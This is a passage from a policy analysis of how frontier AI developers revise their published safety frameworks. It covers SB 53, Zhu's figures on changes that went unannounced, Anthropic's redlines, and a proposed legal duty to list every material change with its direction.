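Finally, a duty to explain modifications does not apply when a developer leaves an outdated policy unchanged. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI declared Astra Critical, apparently before publishing the revised framework. The yearly assessments are better suited to this problem. In its assessment of the Frontier Governance Framework, for example, OpenAI must consider whether the document is still adequate.

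### OpenAI's request and the White House accord

In August 2026, OpenAI became the first major AI developer to ask California to change SB 53, a law it had opposed. According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. They would also need stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

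The request followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which had not triggered any disclosure duty under the law. Granting it would close a gap in how the law covers incidents, but none of the changes Constantin lists would make developers explain their revisions more fully.

The following month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with the White House to commitments that include internal controls on their models, independent audits, and a board-level committee to review progress reports on the controls. The White House announced no way of enforcing the commitments, and President Trump called them "morally binding", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

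Outside auditors could help readers trust what a company reports, but their effect on revisions depends on which versions of the framework they read. Zhu warns that an auditor who works only from the current framework "inherits every silent change as the new baseline". A company could then pass an audit against a rule it had recently weakened. Auditors could avoid some of this problem by keeping a copy of the framework from the day they start and reporting every later change. They would also need older versions to find commitments the company weakened before then.

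### Have developers become clearer since SB 53?

Zhu compared revisions from before and after SB 53 took effect. The first two rows below give Zhu's figures, and the last applies the same counts to the two companies with a scored revision in both periods:

| Material changes | Before 1 January 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Not clearly announced (strict rate) | 92 of 153 (60%) | 160 of 239 (67%) |
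| Not announced at all (lenient rate) | 35 of 153 (23%) | 83 of 239 (35%) |
| Not clearly announced, Anthropic and Google DeepMind only | 68 of 111 (61%) | 71 of 113 (63%) |

There is no sign of improvement, but the figures come from only three revisions before the law and five after it, so Zhu makes no causal claim. Part of the rise also reflects a change in which companies were revising, since Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the later group. The combined rate for the two companies that appear in both groups barely changed, although Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48% and Anthropic's rose from 56% to 67%.

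These rates leave out xAI, which may be the clearest test of the law. xAI published no explanation for its revision of 30 June 2026. If SB 53 covers the company and the revision was a material modification, a justification was due by 30 July. Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law, and a regulator would have to decide whether both conditions were met before finding a violation.

Developers could also comply fully and still leave readers uninformed, because a justification explains why a framework changed, not which commitments changed. Microsoft clearly announced only three of 21 material changes in its 2026 changelog, which has six items and 291 words. Listing changes did not help much in general. Developers that itemised their changes failed to clearly announce 61% of them, compared with 70% for those that used prose. With only eight revisions, that difference could easily be chance.

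### What a redline adds

Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions. To see what the redlines add, Zhu traced all 61 commitments through the change from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline for that change contains 15 edits. Six are editorial and the other nine produce the five material changes, so a reader who went through the whole redline would find all five.

The two written accounts that Anthropic published alongside the redline are less complete. Its web page describes two changes and mentions smaller edits for style and clarity. The changelog inside the policy lists a third change, to how Anthropic uses internal feedback about its Risk Reports, but doesn't explain what changed. Neither account mentions that Anthropic also changed which earlier models it uses for comparison when deciding whether a Risk Report must cover an internal model. Of the three documents, only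 the redline shows these last two changes clearly.

But a redline marks every change the same way, whether it adds a comma or weakens a promise. Anthropic's published material doesn't show whether those two changes strengthened or weakened the policy. Readers have to work that out by comparing the old and new wording, which is manageable with 15 edits but much harder when a company reorganises a whole document.

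Anthropic's largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0, has no redline. Because the revision was a complete rewrite, a redline would probably have marked most of the old policy as deleted and most of the new one as added. Readers would still have had to match each old commitment with its replacement, if it had one.

### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that the law should make developers list each material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. These examples show the difference from what developers published:

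| Developer | What its account told readers | What a full entry could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | "Adjusting the update cadence" | Weakened: we will discuss improvements at least every twelve months, not every six |
| Naver | It replaced a "single performance-based criterion" with several others | Weakened: we no longer aim to evaluate systems every quarter, or sooner if performance rises sixfold |
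| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Nothing about this change | Moved: our plans for security audits are now in the Frontier Compliance Framework, with fewer details |

The last entry matters because a reader who found the new passage might think nothing had changed. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy described sample-based audits of its security controls and regular tests by renowned outside experts. The compliance framework's commitments to regular testing and independent review are more general. Moves like this are easy to miss, and developers did not clearly announce six of the eight that Zhu found.

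The duty would not be very burdensome for small revisions. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy would have needed five entries. Version 3.0 would have needed 86, but the company's drafters were better placed to produce that list than outsiders who had to reconstruct it. The drafters would also have to judge only whether each change is material and which way it goes, and the AI models in Zhu's tests mostly agreed on both.

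Developers could still follow the duty in form only. Zhu gives the example of a company that publishes a redline marking every edit but doesn't flag the ones that matter. A company could also call a weaker promise a clarification and leave it off the list, or bury it among dozens of trivial entries. If a change makes a policy stricter in some ways and weaker in others, the company could list only the stricter part. Anthropic could truthfully have done this when it changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

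A regulator could make these tactics harder by defining a material change, as Zhu does, and requiring companies to report both parts of a mixed change. It could also compare a sample of entries with the texts. The AI Office already receives every update from the Code's signatories, so it could calculate each company's silent revision rate without new legal power. The reporting duty should also cover companion documents, because a company could otherwise move a promise out of its main framework and weaken it in a document that fewer people read.

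### Do any of the rules look further back?

A complete list of changes would still compare each version only with the one before it. A promise that weakened three times would appear as three separate entries, possibly years apart. Most of the existing rules have the same limit or don't compare texts at all:

| Rule or practice | What it compares |
|---|---|
| SB 53's justification | No particular earlier text, only the reason for the modification |
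| The Code's changelog | Each update with the version it replaced |
| OpenAI's yearly assessment | The current framework with current laws, capabilities and practices |
| Anthropic's changelog and redlines | Each version with the previous one |
| Anthropic's yearly outside review | The company's conduct with its main procedural commitments |
| Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report | The policy with its state at the previous Risk Report |
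| Anthropic's archive of Roadmap goals | Each goal's outcome with an earlier wording and target date |

Only Anthropic's last two practices cover changes from further back. The August Risk Report summarizes changes from several versions of the policy, so it shows readers more of the policy's history than any one redline. But Anthropic's policy does not list this summary among the required contents of a Risk Report, and the next report will cover only changes made since August.

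Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* comes closest to a fixed baseline because it keeps earlier wordings of the company's goals. But it covers only the Roadmap, whose goals are not hard commitments.

Anthropic also promises to keep past Roadmaps available, but for the main policy it promises only to "maintain the current version" on its website. The company still lists earlier versions of the policy there. A legal duty to keep every version public would let readers rely on that continuing, and it would have prevented the gap in the record of the Frontier Compliance Framework.
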